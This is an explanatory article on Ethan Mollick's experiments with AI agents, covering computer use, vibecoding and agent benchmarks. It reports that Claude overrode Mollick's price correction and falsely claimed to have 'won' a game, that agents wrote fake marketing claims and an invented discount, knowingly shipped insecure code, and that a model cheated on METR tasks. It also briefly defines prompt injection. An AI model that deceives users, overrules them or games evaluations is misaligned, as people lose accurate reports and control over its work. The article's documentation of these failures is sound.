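# Ethan Mollick's writing on AI agents, computer use and vibecoding

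## Mollick's first test of an agent: Claude's computer use in October 2024

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he researches how artificial intelligence is changing work, education and entrepreneurship. He also co-directs the school's Generative AI Labs, which, according to his Wharton faculty profile, *Ethan Mollick*, build prototypes and research how people can gain from AI while limiting its risks. His bestseller *Co-Intelligence* (2024) urged people to treat AI as a co-worker, co-teacher and coach. Its successor, *Co-Existence*, which Penguin Random House (2026) published on 20 October 2026, is about living with machines that outdo people in some domains and fail badly in others. Mollick also tries out new AI systems publicly in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he says he writes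 every post himself and asks an AI for comments only once he has a complete draft.

Many of Mollick's posts since October 2024 have been about AI agents. He gives an agent a task, quotes his request, and describes the result. He first tested a Claude model that could slowly navigate a desktop by clicking. By 2026 he was testing systems that worked alone for nine hours or more.

### Chatbots, agents and the jagged frontier

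When a user types a request to a chatbot, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) writes a reply, and nothing more happens until the user types again. Mollick calls using a chatbot well "co-intelligence", in which the person and the machine work back and forth and the person guides each step.

An agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little human input. Mollick remarked in 2024 that no one exactly agreed on the definition, but he uses the term in this sense. Delegation means handing an agent a whole task and judging the finished result. Mistakes can go uncorrected for longer than in a chat, where the user sees each intermediate result and can correct it. An agent's mistake at the fifth step may affect the next fifty before anyone looks.

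How often that happens depends on what Mollick and his co-authors call the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, even when they look equally hard. The term comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Mollick and others, which Wharton summarises. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. On a task the researchers chose because it lay outside the frontier, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. A long task is more likely than a short one to include something AI does badly, so the unevenness should matter more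 for agents than it did for chatbots.

### How Mollick tests

His trials of agents are much less rigorous than that experiment. He picks the task, usually runs it once or with a few rounds of feedback, and judges the result himself. He has no control group and doesn't count how often the same request fails. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested a new Claude model. He rated its business plan against what he would expect from his MBA students, and checked its website about a 1941 poetry course by reading it and consulting other AIs.

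Developers also often give Mollick early access to their systems. He used the October 2024 system in the week before its announcement, and he had early access again for Mollick (2026), *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. Introducing a conversation with him in Topol and Mollick (2026), *Ethan Mollick on AI*, the physician Eric Topol stressed that Mollick evaluates models independently and takes no funding from AI companies. That helps with the worry about bias, but the sample is still small, and a system that succeeds once when Mollick tries it might fail on half of the next ten attempts.

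Still, the 2024 trials are most useful as detailed accounts of single attempts, which can show how a system goes wrong in a way that a success rate cannot.

### The computer-use cycle

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, released a feature called computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer as a person does, by reading the screen, moving the pointer and typing. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the company contrasted this with making a specific tool for each job. A model that can operate a computer through its screen can in principle use any program designed for people.

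The model comes without a computer of its own. As the programmer Simon Willison explained on launch day (Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*), the user has to provide one and send Claude screenshots of its current state. A harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and a place to act, connects the two. The work then goes round in a cycle:

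1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's goal.
2. The model interprets the picture and chooses the next action, for instance a click at a certain pixel position or some text to type.
3. The harness performs that click or keystroke on the computer.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot, from which the model can see what changed, correct itself if necessary, and choose again.

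This loop of acting, observing and correcting, which *Claude Controls Computers* also describes, continues until the model judges the task complete. TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* pointed out that the model receives a series of stills, so it can miss anything that appears only briefly, such as a notification. The same article recounts a coding demonstration in which Claude stopped work and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and listed scrolling, dragging and zooming among its difficulties.

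The company also sent Mollick four prompting hints. It advised him to stick to simple, well-specified tasks and spell out the steps, to have Claude use keyboard shortcuts when menus were hard to operate, and to include examples of the model succeeding when a task was repeatable. Claude sometimes assumed an action had worked without checking, so the fourth hint was to tell it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the outcome before moving on.

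### A lesson plan and a paperclip factory

Mollick asked Claude to do much more than simple tasks with explicit steps. He described his requests in *When you give a Claude a mouse*, which he published on One Useful Thing on the day of the launch. In his test, Claude controlled a remote desktop with ordinary office programs and could install others.

Mollick first asked Claude for a high-school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, with the book broken into readable chunks, assignments tied to the Common Core (a set of American school standards), and everything in a single spreadsheet. Claude downloaded the book, looked up lesson plans on the web, opened a spreadsheet program and filled in a first version. Then it looked up the standards and revised the draft. Because the system was slow, Mollick walked away from the computer and came back to finished drafts. He thought the results "not bad"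 and saw no obvious errors, though he said there might be some. This was an easy test to pass, since many different lesson plans would have been acceptable.

Mollick tested Claude's limits with Paperclip Clicker, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips and ends up destroying humanity. The player begins by pressing a button to make one clip at a time, and new options appear as the business grows. Mollick gave Claude the web address and told it to win.

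Claude worked out at once what kind of game it was and started clicking, taking screenshots to look for new options and summarising its progress every fifteen clicks or so. It planned dozens of moves ahead. It expected new features to appear at 50 paperclips, and when none did, it recognised the mistake and tried another strategy. It made over 100 moves without asking Mollick anything before the remote desktop crashed. The Decoder's *AI researcher tests Claude's ability to play humanity-destroying game with mixed results* reports that Claude played "for hours on end", but Mollick says it was nearly an hour. He calls that hour uninterrupted, but he did interrupt Claude about the price of paperclips, so he must mean that Claude never stopped to consult him.

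Doing well in the game requires experimenting with the price. Claude raised the price and compared the results, as a company does in an A/B test (trying two versions to see which performs better). But it aimed for the highest demand when it should have looked at revenue, and it also miscalculated profits, so it left the price low and kept clicking.

An invented example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that each clip costs 4 cents to make and that buyers respond to the price as follows:

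| Price per clip | Clips sold per minute | Revenue per minute | Profit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 100 | $10.00 | $6.00 |
| 20 cents | 70 | $14.00 | $11.20 |
| 40 cents | 25 | $10.00 | $9.00 |

Doubling the price from 10 to 20 cents loses 30% of sales but raises revenue by 40%, because each remaining sale brings in twice as much. Doubling it again loses more than half of the remaining sales, and revenue falls. A player who looks only at the number of clips sold will choose 10 cents, the least profitable of the three prices. If the next machine costs $56, that player needs nine minutes and twenty seconds to afford it, compared with five minutes at 20 cents.

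The player does nothing visibly wrong during those extra four minutes, and Claude was in much the same position. It found the right button, pressed it, and saw the count go up. Its experiment was also sensible. Its one mistake was the conclusion it drew from the experiment, which led it to follow a poor plan through dozens of correctly executed clicks. Checking a new screenshot after each action could not have helped much, because this shows whether a click had its intended effect, and the clicks did.

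After a few dozen more paperclips, Mollick told Claude to raise the price. Claude did so, but then ran into the same arithmetic problem and overruled him by lowering the price again. He had to try several more times before it corrected the error. This is perhaps the most worrying moment of the trial for anyone hoping to supervise an agent by occasional correction, because Mollick had the right answer and stated it clearly.

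After the crash, Mollick restarted the agent and hinted that it was a computer and should use its abilities. Claude wrote a program to play the game automatically, but the code did not quite work, so it went back to the mouse and keyboard. The failure did little harm, presumably because a program that does not run is easy to notice. On this second attempt, Claude also avoided the pricing error and developed a fairly complex strategy as the game grew.

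Then the desktop crashed again. Claude tried several repairs and gave up. In the message that The Decoder reproduces, it announced that it had "won" by "reaching a significant milestone" within the technical constraints. The crash was not Claude's fault, but the report was false, and a user who had delegated the game and read only the final message would have been misled about the result.

Mollick also had Claude shop on Amazon and research stocks. He found the shopping frustrating because Claude's product research was generic and did not match his tastes. For the stock research, Claude assembled a good spreadsheet of financial data but based its recommendations on surface-level indicators such as the price-earnings ratio (a share's price divided by the company's earnings per share). Mollick thought it did better than many human interns would, but he still would not delegate such work to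 it.

### Mollick's verdict in 2024

The change in his own role struck Mollick most. With a chatbot, he would have had to direct every stage of the lesson plan, but with the agent he gave instructions and received drafts to comment on. He found it hard to use the agent as a co-intelligence, adding his own knowledge along the way, because it did not check in regularly and was difficult to steer. He expected that guiding agents would take a very different approach to prompting.

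Mollick found Claude fragile because, although it coped with many kinds of error, a single pricing error led it to waste considerable time. This mattered more because agents were neither fast nor cheap. He thought they were good enough for a few jobs, such as compiling frequent reports from several websites and specialised programs. He left open whether they would ever become generally useful, but concluded that they were "going to be a very big deal indeed".

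Anthropic's measurements from the same month suggest that Claude did better on the lesson plan than it usually did on computer tasks. Anthropic tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop and web applications, where a script checks the outcome. The *Model Card Addendum* reports that Claude succeeded on 14.9% of tasks when it could take 15 steps and 22% when it could take 50, compared with 72.36% for people. On workflows that ran across several applications, as the *Gatsby* task did, its success rate was only 10.9% even with 50 steps. These results are hard to compare with Mollick's because OSWorld requires an exact result and a lesson plan does not.

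### Computer use since then

Those scores are now out of date. By March 2026 Mollick was using Claude Cowork, a version of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code made for office workers. Cowork connects to other programs through connectors, direct links to services such as email, and takes over the mouse and keyboard only when no connector exists. An addition called Dispatch let him send it instructions from his phone.

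In One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, Mollick describes asking Claude to check whether the graph on the third slide of a presentation was up to date and to replace it if not. Claude opened the slides and searched his computer for newer data. When he sent a link to a more recent paper, Claude downloaded the PDF, found the newer graph, cut out the image and put it into the slide. It got stuck once, when a website blocked a download. Mollick was impressed overall, but he called computer use "impressive as a concept and error-prone in practice", which is close to how Anthropic described it in 2024. Part of the progress had come from giving agents ways to work without using the screen.

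Four months later, Mollick was more positive. Willison (2026) observed that Mollick's regular guide to choosing an AI had been all about chat a year before and was now mostly about agents. The guide, published in July on One Useful Thing, defined an agentic system as one that "gives an AI a computer to use", either the AI company's virtual machine or the user's own computer. Mollick told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to download Blender, a 3D modelling program, and make an otter that was using a laptop on an airplane. It took over his computer and made the model. Mollick has no idea how Blender works and could not have guided it.

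An agent's mistakes could also now do more harm than mispricing a paperclip on a remote desktop, which hurts nobody. In July Mollick asked both ChatGPT and Claude to prepare a seminar and answer any outstanding messages about it. Claude stopped at a draft, but ChatGPT sent the email. Mollick blamed himself because he had earlier given ChatGPT permission to send mail. He advised readers to keep approval switched on for anything that sends, spends or deletes, partly because of prompt injection, in which text on a website or in an email tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions.

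Agents now score much higher on benchmarks of short tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table for a revised version of OSWorld, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent at 90.2%. But the median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 workflows with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a tutorial, extracting the amount from messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and adapting when a new message changes the task halfway through.

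Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the short tasks, completed 20.6% of these workflows. It earned 54.8% under partial scoring, which gives credit for each checkpoint reached. Agents lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification, but they rarely had trouble with clicking. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. Claude had failed in a similar way in Mollick's paperclip game, where it made competent moves based on a mistaken understanding of the task.

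Newer models have raised these scores within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced further gains in computer use. The benchmark tracker Steel classes the 72.6% as a partial score. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% by partial scoring and 41.7% by strict completion, but on a version with modified tasks and grading, so these scores can't be compared directly with the others. On that version, the agent left more than half of the workflows unfinished or wrong in some respect.

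## Making software without programming: the 2025 and 2026 experiments

In the 2024 paperclip trial, Claude wrote a program to play the game on its behalf, but the program did not quite work. Within a few months, Mollick was asking agents for whole programs and getting ones that ran.

### Karpathy's term and Mollick's wider use of it

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and experienced programmer, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in early February 2025. In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he describes giving in to the vibes and forgetting "that the code even exists". He accepts every change the AI proposes without reading it and pastes error messages back in without comment. If the AI can't fix a bug, he works around it or asks for random changes until it goes away. He calls this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

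Many people now use the term "vibecoding" for any programming with an AI. In *Vibe Coding*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) uses it only when nobody looks at the code. He calls it agentic programming when a programmer has an AI write all the code but still reviews the result. He thinks vibecoding best suits disposable software, used only by its maker or by a small group who understand the risks.

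Mollick could not have reviewed the code, because he programs in only a few languages, mostly for statistics. He also describes vibecoding more loosely than Karpathy does, as asking an AI to create something and giving it feedback along the way. That description is not limited to software, and Mollick went on to "vibework" on a course and a research paper.

### A fire truck game for thirteen dollars

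Mollick reported these experiments in *Speaking things into existence*, which One Useful Thing published in March 2025. He used Claude Code, then new, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It required Linux, which he had no experience with, so he first had Claude talk him through the installation.

Mollick asked Claude for a 3D game where he could place buildings and then drive through the town. About four minutes later, with no further input, Claude opened a working version in his browser. Mollick found it a little boring and suggested a fire truck, burning buildings and traffic, which Claude added in a couple of minutes. In his third prompt, he complained that the truck's wheels appeared only when it moved, that fires did not spread and that everything looked very 1980s, and he told Claude to "make it all so much better". In the fourth, he asked for a way to reset the board, more realistic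 buildings and a rival helicopter. The finished game was blocky, but it had missions, a day and night cycle, and a computer-controlled competitor.

All of these requests concern what a player sees, so someone who can't program can make them. But between the third and fourth prompts the game broke, and Mollick had no idea why. He could only tell Claude about the errors and wait for it to try something. After twenty minutes the game ran again. It had cost about $5 in fees to make, and fixing this one bug cost another $8. The bug turned out to be fairly simple, and Mollick thought a better programmer might have recognised immediately that it lay in how the game loaded its files or responded to events.

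Mollick concluded that vibecoding "isn't about eliminating expertise but redistributing it". The person no longer writes each line of code but must know enough to guide the AI, work out what has gone wrong and judge the result. He calls the least a person needs to know for a given project "minimum viable knowledge", after "minimum viable product", a startup term for the simplest version of a product that a company can test on customers.

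His other two experiments in the essay are better evidence for this claim because he knew the subjects. He asked Manus, a general-purpose agent from China, for an interactive course on elevator pitching (presenting a business idea in a minute or so) that drew on the best academic advice. Manus wrote a checklist, researched the topic on the web and built the pages. The course covered many of the basics without obvious errors. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, saw instantly that it had too much text and gave students nothing to do. He asked in one more sentence for interactive exercises and good videos, and the course improved considerably.

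For the research paper, Mollick used crowdfunding data he had collected nearly a decade earlier and never analysed. He had OpenAI's Deep Research tool summarise the literature, checked the summary, and gave it to ChatGPT with the data. The AI suggested hypotheses, Mollick chose one, and they tested it together. Another OpenAI model, o1-pro, then wrote the paper. This took under an hour instead of the weeks he would normally have needed. He thought the paper "far from a blockbuster" but a solid contribution, subject to more checking. The AI several times proposed methods that were statistically valid but that Mollick, who knew the data, could tell were inappropriate.

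Those rejected methods support his claim better than the $8 bug does. Anyone can see that a game won't start, and Mollick got his repaired without understanding the fault, but a paper that uses the wrong method looks finished. Knowing how to program would have saved him a little money and twenty minutes, whereas without his knowledge of the data he might have published something false. As agents get better at repairing obvious faults, minimum viable knowledge should become mostly the ability to notice faults that are hard to see.

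Studies differ on which programmers gain most from AI. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti and colleagues found that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. Their productivity data end in 2024, before Claude Code existed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026 and found that AI tools raised coding activity most among the less active ones. Less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, though, and both studies cover people who already programmed.

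### One request for a business

In January 2026 Mollick tried to contribute no knowledge of his own. *Claude Code and What Comes Next*, published on One Useful Thing on 7 January, describes how he asked Claude Code, by then running Claude Opus 4.5, to invent and build an online startup that would make him $1,000 a month. He told it that "i shouldn't have to do anything at all except run some program".

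Claude asked Mollick three multiple-choice questions and decided to sell sets of 500 prompts for professional users at $39. It then worked alone for 74 minutes, creating hundreds of files of code and prompts, and gave him a single file to run. Running the file launched a working online shop that could have taken real payments. Mollick removed the sales link before showing the site to his readers, because Claude had filled it with "very sketchy fake marketing claims".

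He also had Claude take over his web browser and test the site while posing as various kinds of user. Its report was fairly optimistic. Mollick knew that AIs tend to flatter, so he asked for a more critical one, and Claude then spotted the fake reviews. Apparently it could have recognised them as a problem from the start.

### How the harness kept Claude working

Mollick attributes the leap in ability to models that had become better at working alone and correcting their own errors, and to the better harnesses companies had built around them. He tested both together, so his trial can't show how much each contributed. But the harness explains how a model with a limited memory could keep going for so long.

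A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Mollick puts this at 150,000 words or more, which has to hold the entire conversation and every document and image the model has read. When the window fills up, an ordinary chatbot drops the oldest part of the conversation. This rarely matters in casual chat, but in programming it can mean that one part of the code drops out of the window while the agent reads another.

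Claude Code instead "compacts" the conversation. It stops, writes notes on what it has done and where it was, clears the window, and starts again by reading the notes and reviewing its progress. This happened while Claude was testing the startup's website. The programs and reports it has produced stay on the computer as files, which it can reopen, but anything not in the notes or a file is lost.

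Other parts of the harness save space in the context window. A skill is a set of instructions and tools for one kind of job, such as building a website or a spreadsheet. Claude loads it only when the job comes up, so the user doesn't have to supply the right prompt at each stage. Claude can also start subagents, which are other AIs with their own context windows. It can give them specialised work, run several at once, or pass easy tasks to cheaper models. Mollick made one subagent for research and another for creating images.

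The harness also connects Claude to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for companies to give any AI access to their products. For example, publishers use it to let agents read scientific papers, and payment companies to let agents analyse financial data. Since Claude Code works on the user's own computer, it can open and change files, run programs and use the browser.

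Mollick warned that with that access the AI might delete the wrong files, run code with unintended consequences or get at sensitive data in the browser. He told readers to make backups, confine Claude to a dedicated folder and keep it away from "anything you can't afford to lose".

### The game that never got stuck

While writing the essay, Mollick had Claude build a second game, a simulation of history in which civilizations rise and fall and develop their own languages, cultures and economies. Every few minutes he made another seemingly impossible request, asking for plate tectonics and weather, then family trees for the rulers, then an AI to narrate events dramatically. Claude playtested each change before delivering a new version. Mollick wrote that, unlike in his earlier vibecoding, the AI never got stuck or went in circles, but he was sure a competent coder would find the game full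 of issues.

Others had more trouble with the same tool. The Argument's *I can't stop yelling at Claude Code* describes using it with the same model over Christmas 2025. Its writer was "incredibly impressed" but compared the experience to yelling at a printer. *I Built a Social App in a Week with Claude Code* (Meiklejohn, 2026) recounts how a change to the way the app's database stored dates and times corrupted the live data on the day Meiklejohn invited most of his friends to join. The feed went down, and each of Claude's attempted repairs made things worse, with wrong column names, broken database commands and incorrect time-zone arithmetic.

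Mollick's game had no users and no important data, so if Claude broke something, it could try again from the previous version. Meiklejohn's app was already in use, and a failed repair could destroy data that new code could not restore. Mollick's remark is good evidence that building a new program had become much easier since the $8 bug, but he did not test whether an agent could keep one running.

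### Would the shop have made $1,000?

Mollick never sold the packs, but he strongly suspected that he would earn the promised $1,000 a month if he ignored his conscience and did so. That would have taken 26 sales a month at $39 each. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) agreed that the site could earn the money, provided one didn't mind ripping people off. When a reader was doubtful, Mollick replied in the comments on One Useful Thing that success "certainly isn't a sure thing", although Claude had also proposed an elaborate marketing strategy. He said his point was that AI was crossing a threshold of capability.

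Dave Karpf replied to Mollick that same month in *What comes next, if Claude Code is as good as people say*. Karpf had not tried Claude Code, but his argument assumes that it works as well as Mollick says. He argues that everyone else could then make the same request, their agents would settle on much the same few ideas, and millions of nearly identical shops would compete for a limited number of buyers. Karpf expects the first sellers to make their $1,000 in the first month, which he calls "entirely a novelty effect", and the income to disappear in the second.

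This could happen quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2,600 people a month will pay $39 each for a prompt pack. That would give 100 shops about $1,000 each a month. If 10,000 shops share the same buyers, the average shop takes in about $10, even before anyone cuts prices.

Demirer and colleagues found that new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether decent ones were going unnoticed among so many, but either would hurt a newcomer's income.

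There is also a little evidence from agents that tried to sell things. In AI Village, a project in which agents pursue goals in public, four agents competed in 2025 to run the most profitable merchandise store. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by an AI, reports that two stores took 40 and 8 orders over about twenty days and the other two took none. The winner advertised a mystery discount of 38.5%, which a rival agent investigated and found did not exist. The project's agents also raised money for charity. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that they collected about $2,000 in 2025 and only $510 in 2026, although the later models were far more capable. Fewer people were following the project, partly because an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. But the organisers had also stopped letting humans chat with the agents, so the drop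 in donations only weakly supports Karpf.

Karpf's argument is strong against the $1,000, but it does not refute Mollick's main point, because agents can flood the market with copies only if they can build a shop from one request. The argument also does not apply to software that people make for themselves, such as Mollick's civilization game, which needs no customers. A seller could also add something harder to copy. One reader suggested that Mollick could charge for picking out the seven prompts he had found most useful from a hundred that Claude had written. That might well work, but Mollick would then be supplying the valuable part himself, and he had asked for a business in which he did nothing.

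### How secure is vibecoded software?

Fowler recommends vibecoding for disposable software, but a shop that takes strangers' money is far from disposable. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined how safe vibecoded software is once it is online. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, a platform for building apps from descriptions. From 74,800 projects, they kept 9,041 that an AI had started and in which it had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the code. They then randomly sampled 200 of the 984 web applications they could reach online.

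Two AI agents each audited every application using two different sets of security instructions. Another agent checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws they reported, and two of the researchers reviewed what remained, counting a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. These checks reduced 11,150 raw reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, with a median of six among those. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. They found that 64% of the applications had broken access control, which means the software fails to check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. This flaw exposed a large amount of customer information on a healthcare provider's platform.

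Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable software by human programmers, so they can't say how much of this is due to vibecoding. They also looked only at open-source projects, but their analysis of the causes is still useful for judging Mollick's claims. More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a security rule that the user had never mentioned, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. An application can do everything its owner asks while breaking such a rule, so trying it out won't reveal the problem. Another 13.5% arose because the agent lost track of a security requirement during the project. In one application, the login page let people in without checking their password because the agent had left itself a note to add the check later and never did.

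The researchers then tested what would help. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times in each of eight set-ups, making 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and each of the other set-ups changed one thing. These are the results for seven of the eight:

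| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Prompt also asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a skill for security | 11.9% |
| Prompt also asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, and anyone can add those words without knowing how to program. The detailed technical prompt made things much worse. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed it more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. This complicates Mollick's idea of minimum viable knowledge, since a user who knows enough to give technical instructions, but not enough to include the security rules, may do worse than one who only says what the software is for.

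No set-up removed all the flaws, so someone still has to check for them. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. Often it left a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing the problem, which is of little use to a vibecoder who never reads the code.

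## When delegating to an agent pays: the 2025 replication test and the 2026 formula

On some tasks, checking an agent's work takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand. In September 2025 Mollick reported a test in which an agent did many hours of academic work and he checked only samples of it. In January 2026 he proposed a rule for deciding when to delegate a task to an agent.

### Reproducing an economics paper

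One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes the test. Mollick had early access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave it the text of a sophisticated economics paper and its data archive. He told Claude to "replicate the findings in this paper from the dataset they uploaded" and, if it couldn't replicate everything, to do what it could. He also asked for the paper's interactions, which test whether one factor changes the effect of another.

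Claude read the paper, sorted through the files, translated the statistical code from Stata into Python, worked through the findings and reported that it had reproduced them. Mollick spot-checked the results and had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, repeat the work. Neither check found a problem. He had similar success with several other papers, though some attempts failed because the files were too large or the data archive had problems. He doesn't say how many papers he tried.

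Mollick uses the word "replicate" in his prompts, but in many fields replicating a finding means collecting new data to see whether it appears again. Rerunning the analysis on the existing data is called reproducing the finding. Mollick acknowledges the difference in a footnote and adds that Claude also applied new statistical approaches to the old data. A reader objected in the comments that this still wasn't replication.

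The reader is right, and the point matters for the "replication crisis", the discovery that many important published findings don't hold up. A reproduction can expose a coding mistake or a table that doesn't follow from the data, but it can't show that a result was a fluke of one sample, and invented data would reproduce perfectly. But Mollick claims only that reproduction could partially resolve the crisis, because agents could check far more papers than people have time for.

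The task also suited an agent because the paper contained the results to check against. This weakens the test a little, since Claude could see the numbers it was supposed to reach, and an agent that tried different analyses until one matched would also report success. Mollick's spot checks make it less likely that Claude did this.

### Why small gains in accuracy allow much longer tasks

Mollick thinks the usual reason for doubting agents, that one failure in a long chain of steps would ruin the whole task, turned out to be wrong. He bases his explanation on *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper by Sinha, Arun and colleagues.

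Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability q, that the steps are independent, and that any error is fatal. It then completes n steps with probability qⁿ. To find the number of steps at which its chance of finishing has dropped to s, set qⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln q

For even odds, s is 0.5. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can go to about 693. The two would look almost equally good on a test of single steps. Even odds are a low standard, though, and to finish 95% of its tasks, the better agent would have to stick to ones of about 51 steps.

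Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that real models behave differently. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. At each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but when they had to answer directly, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

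One reason was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and using a larger model did not prevent this. The accuracy of "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Mollick writes that the latest thinking models are "actually self-correcting", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Sinha and colleagues showed that an earlier mistake did not make these models more likely to make new ones, but their measure of success gave no credit for correcting a mistake. In a running total, a wrong addition at turn 5 leaves every later total wrong, even if the model does every later addition correctly.

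If an agent truly corrects itself, noticing and repairing a share c of its errors, its chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − c). An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors is as reliable as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none. But c is probably high for errors that crash a program and low for errors that leave no trace, such as the price Claude set in the paperclip game.

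### How long a task can agents do?

Mollick also points to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts each agent's success from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and agents usually work several times faster than a person.

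GPT-5, released shortly before Mollick's essay, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

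The exact values are much less reliable than the trend. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. The new set contains longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the older tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

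Statistical choices also affect the estimates. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

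Work that a computer can't grade is a harder test for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, where models had been clearly below it a year earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that those internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

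Mollick needs only the trend in METR's chart to argue that agents are improving quickly, and that trend holds up well. But someone deciding whether to delegate a task needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed at it, which the chart can't show.

### GDPval: agents against experienced professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew on their own work to write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although Grok's work occasionally included its own name.

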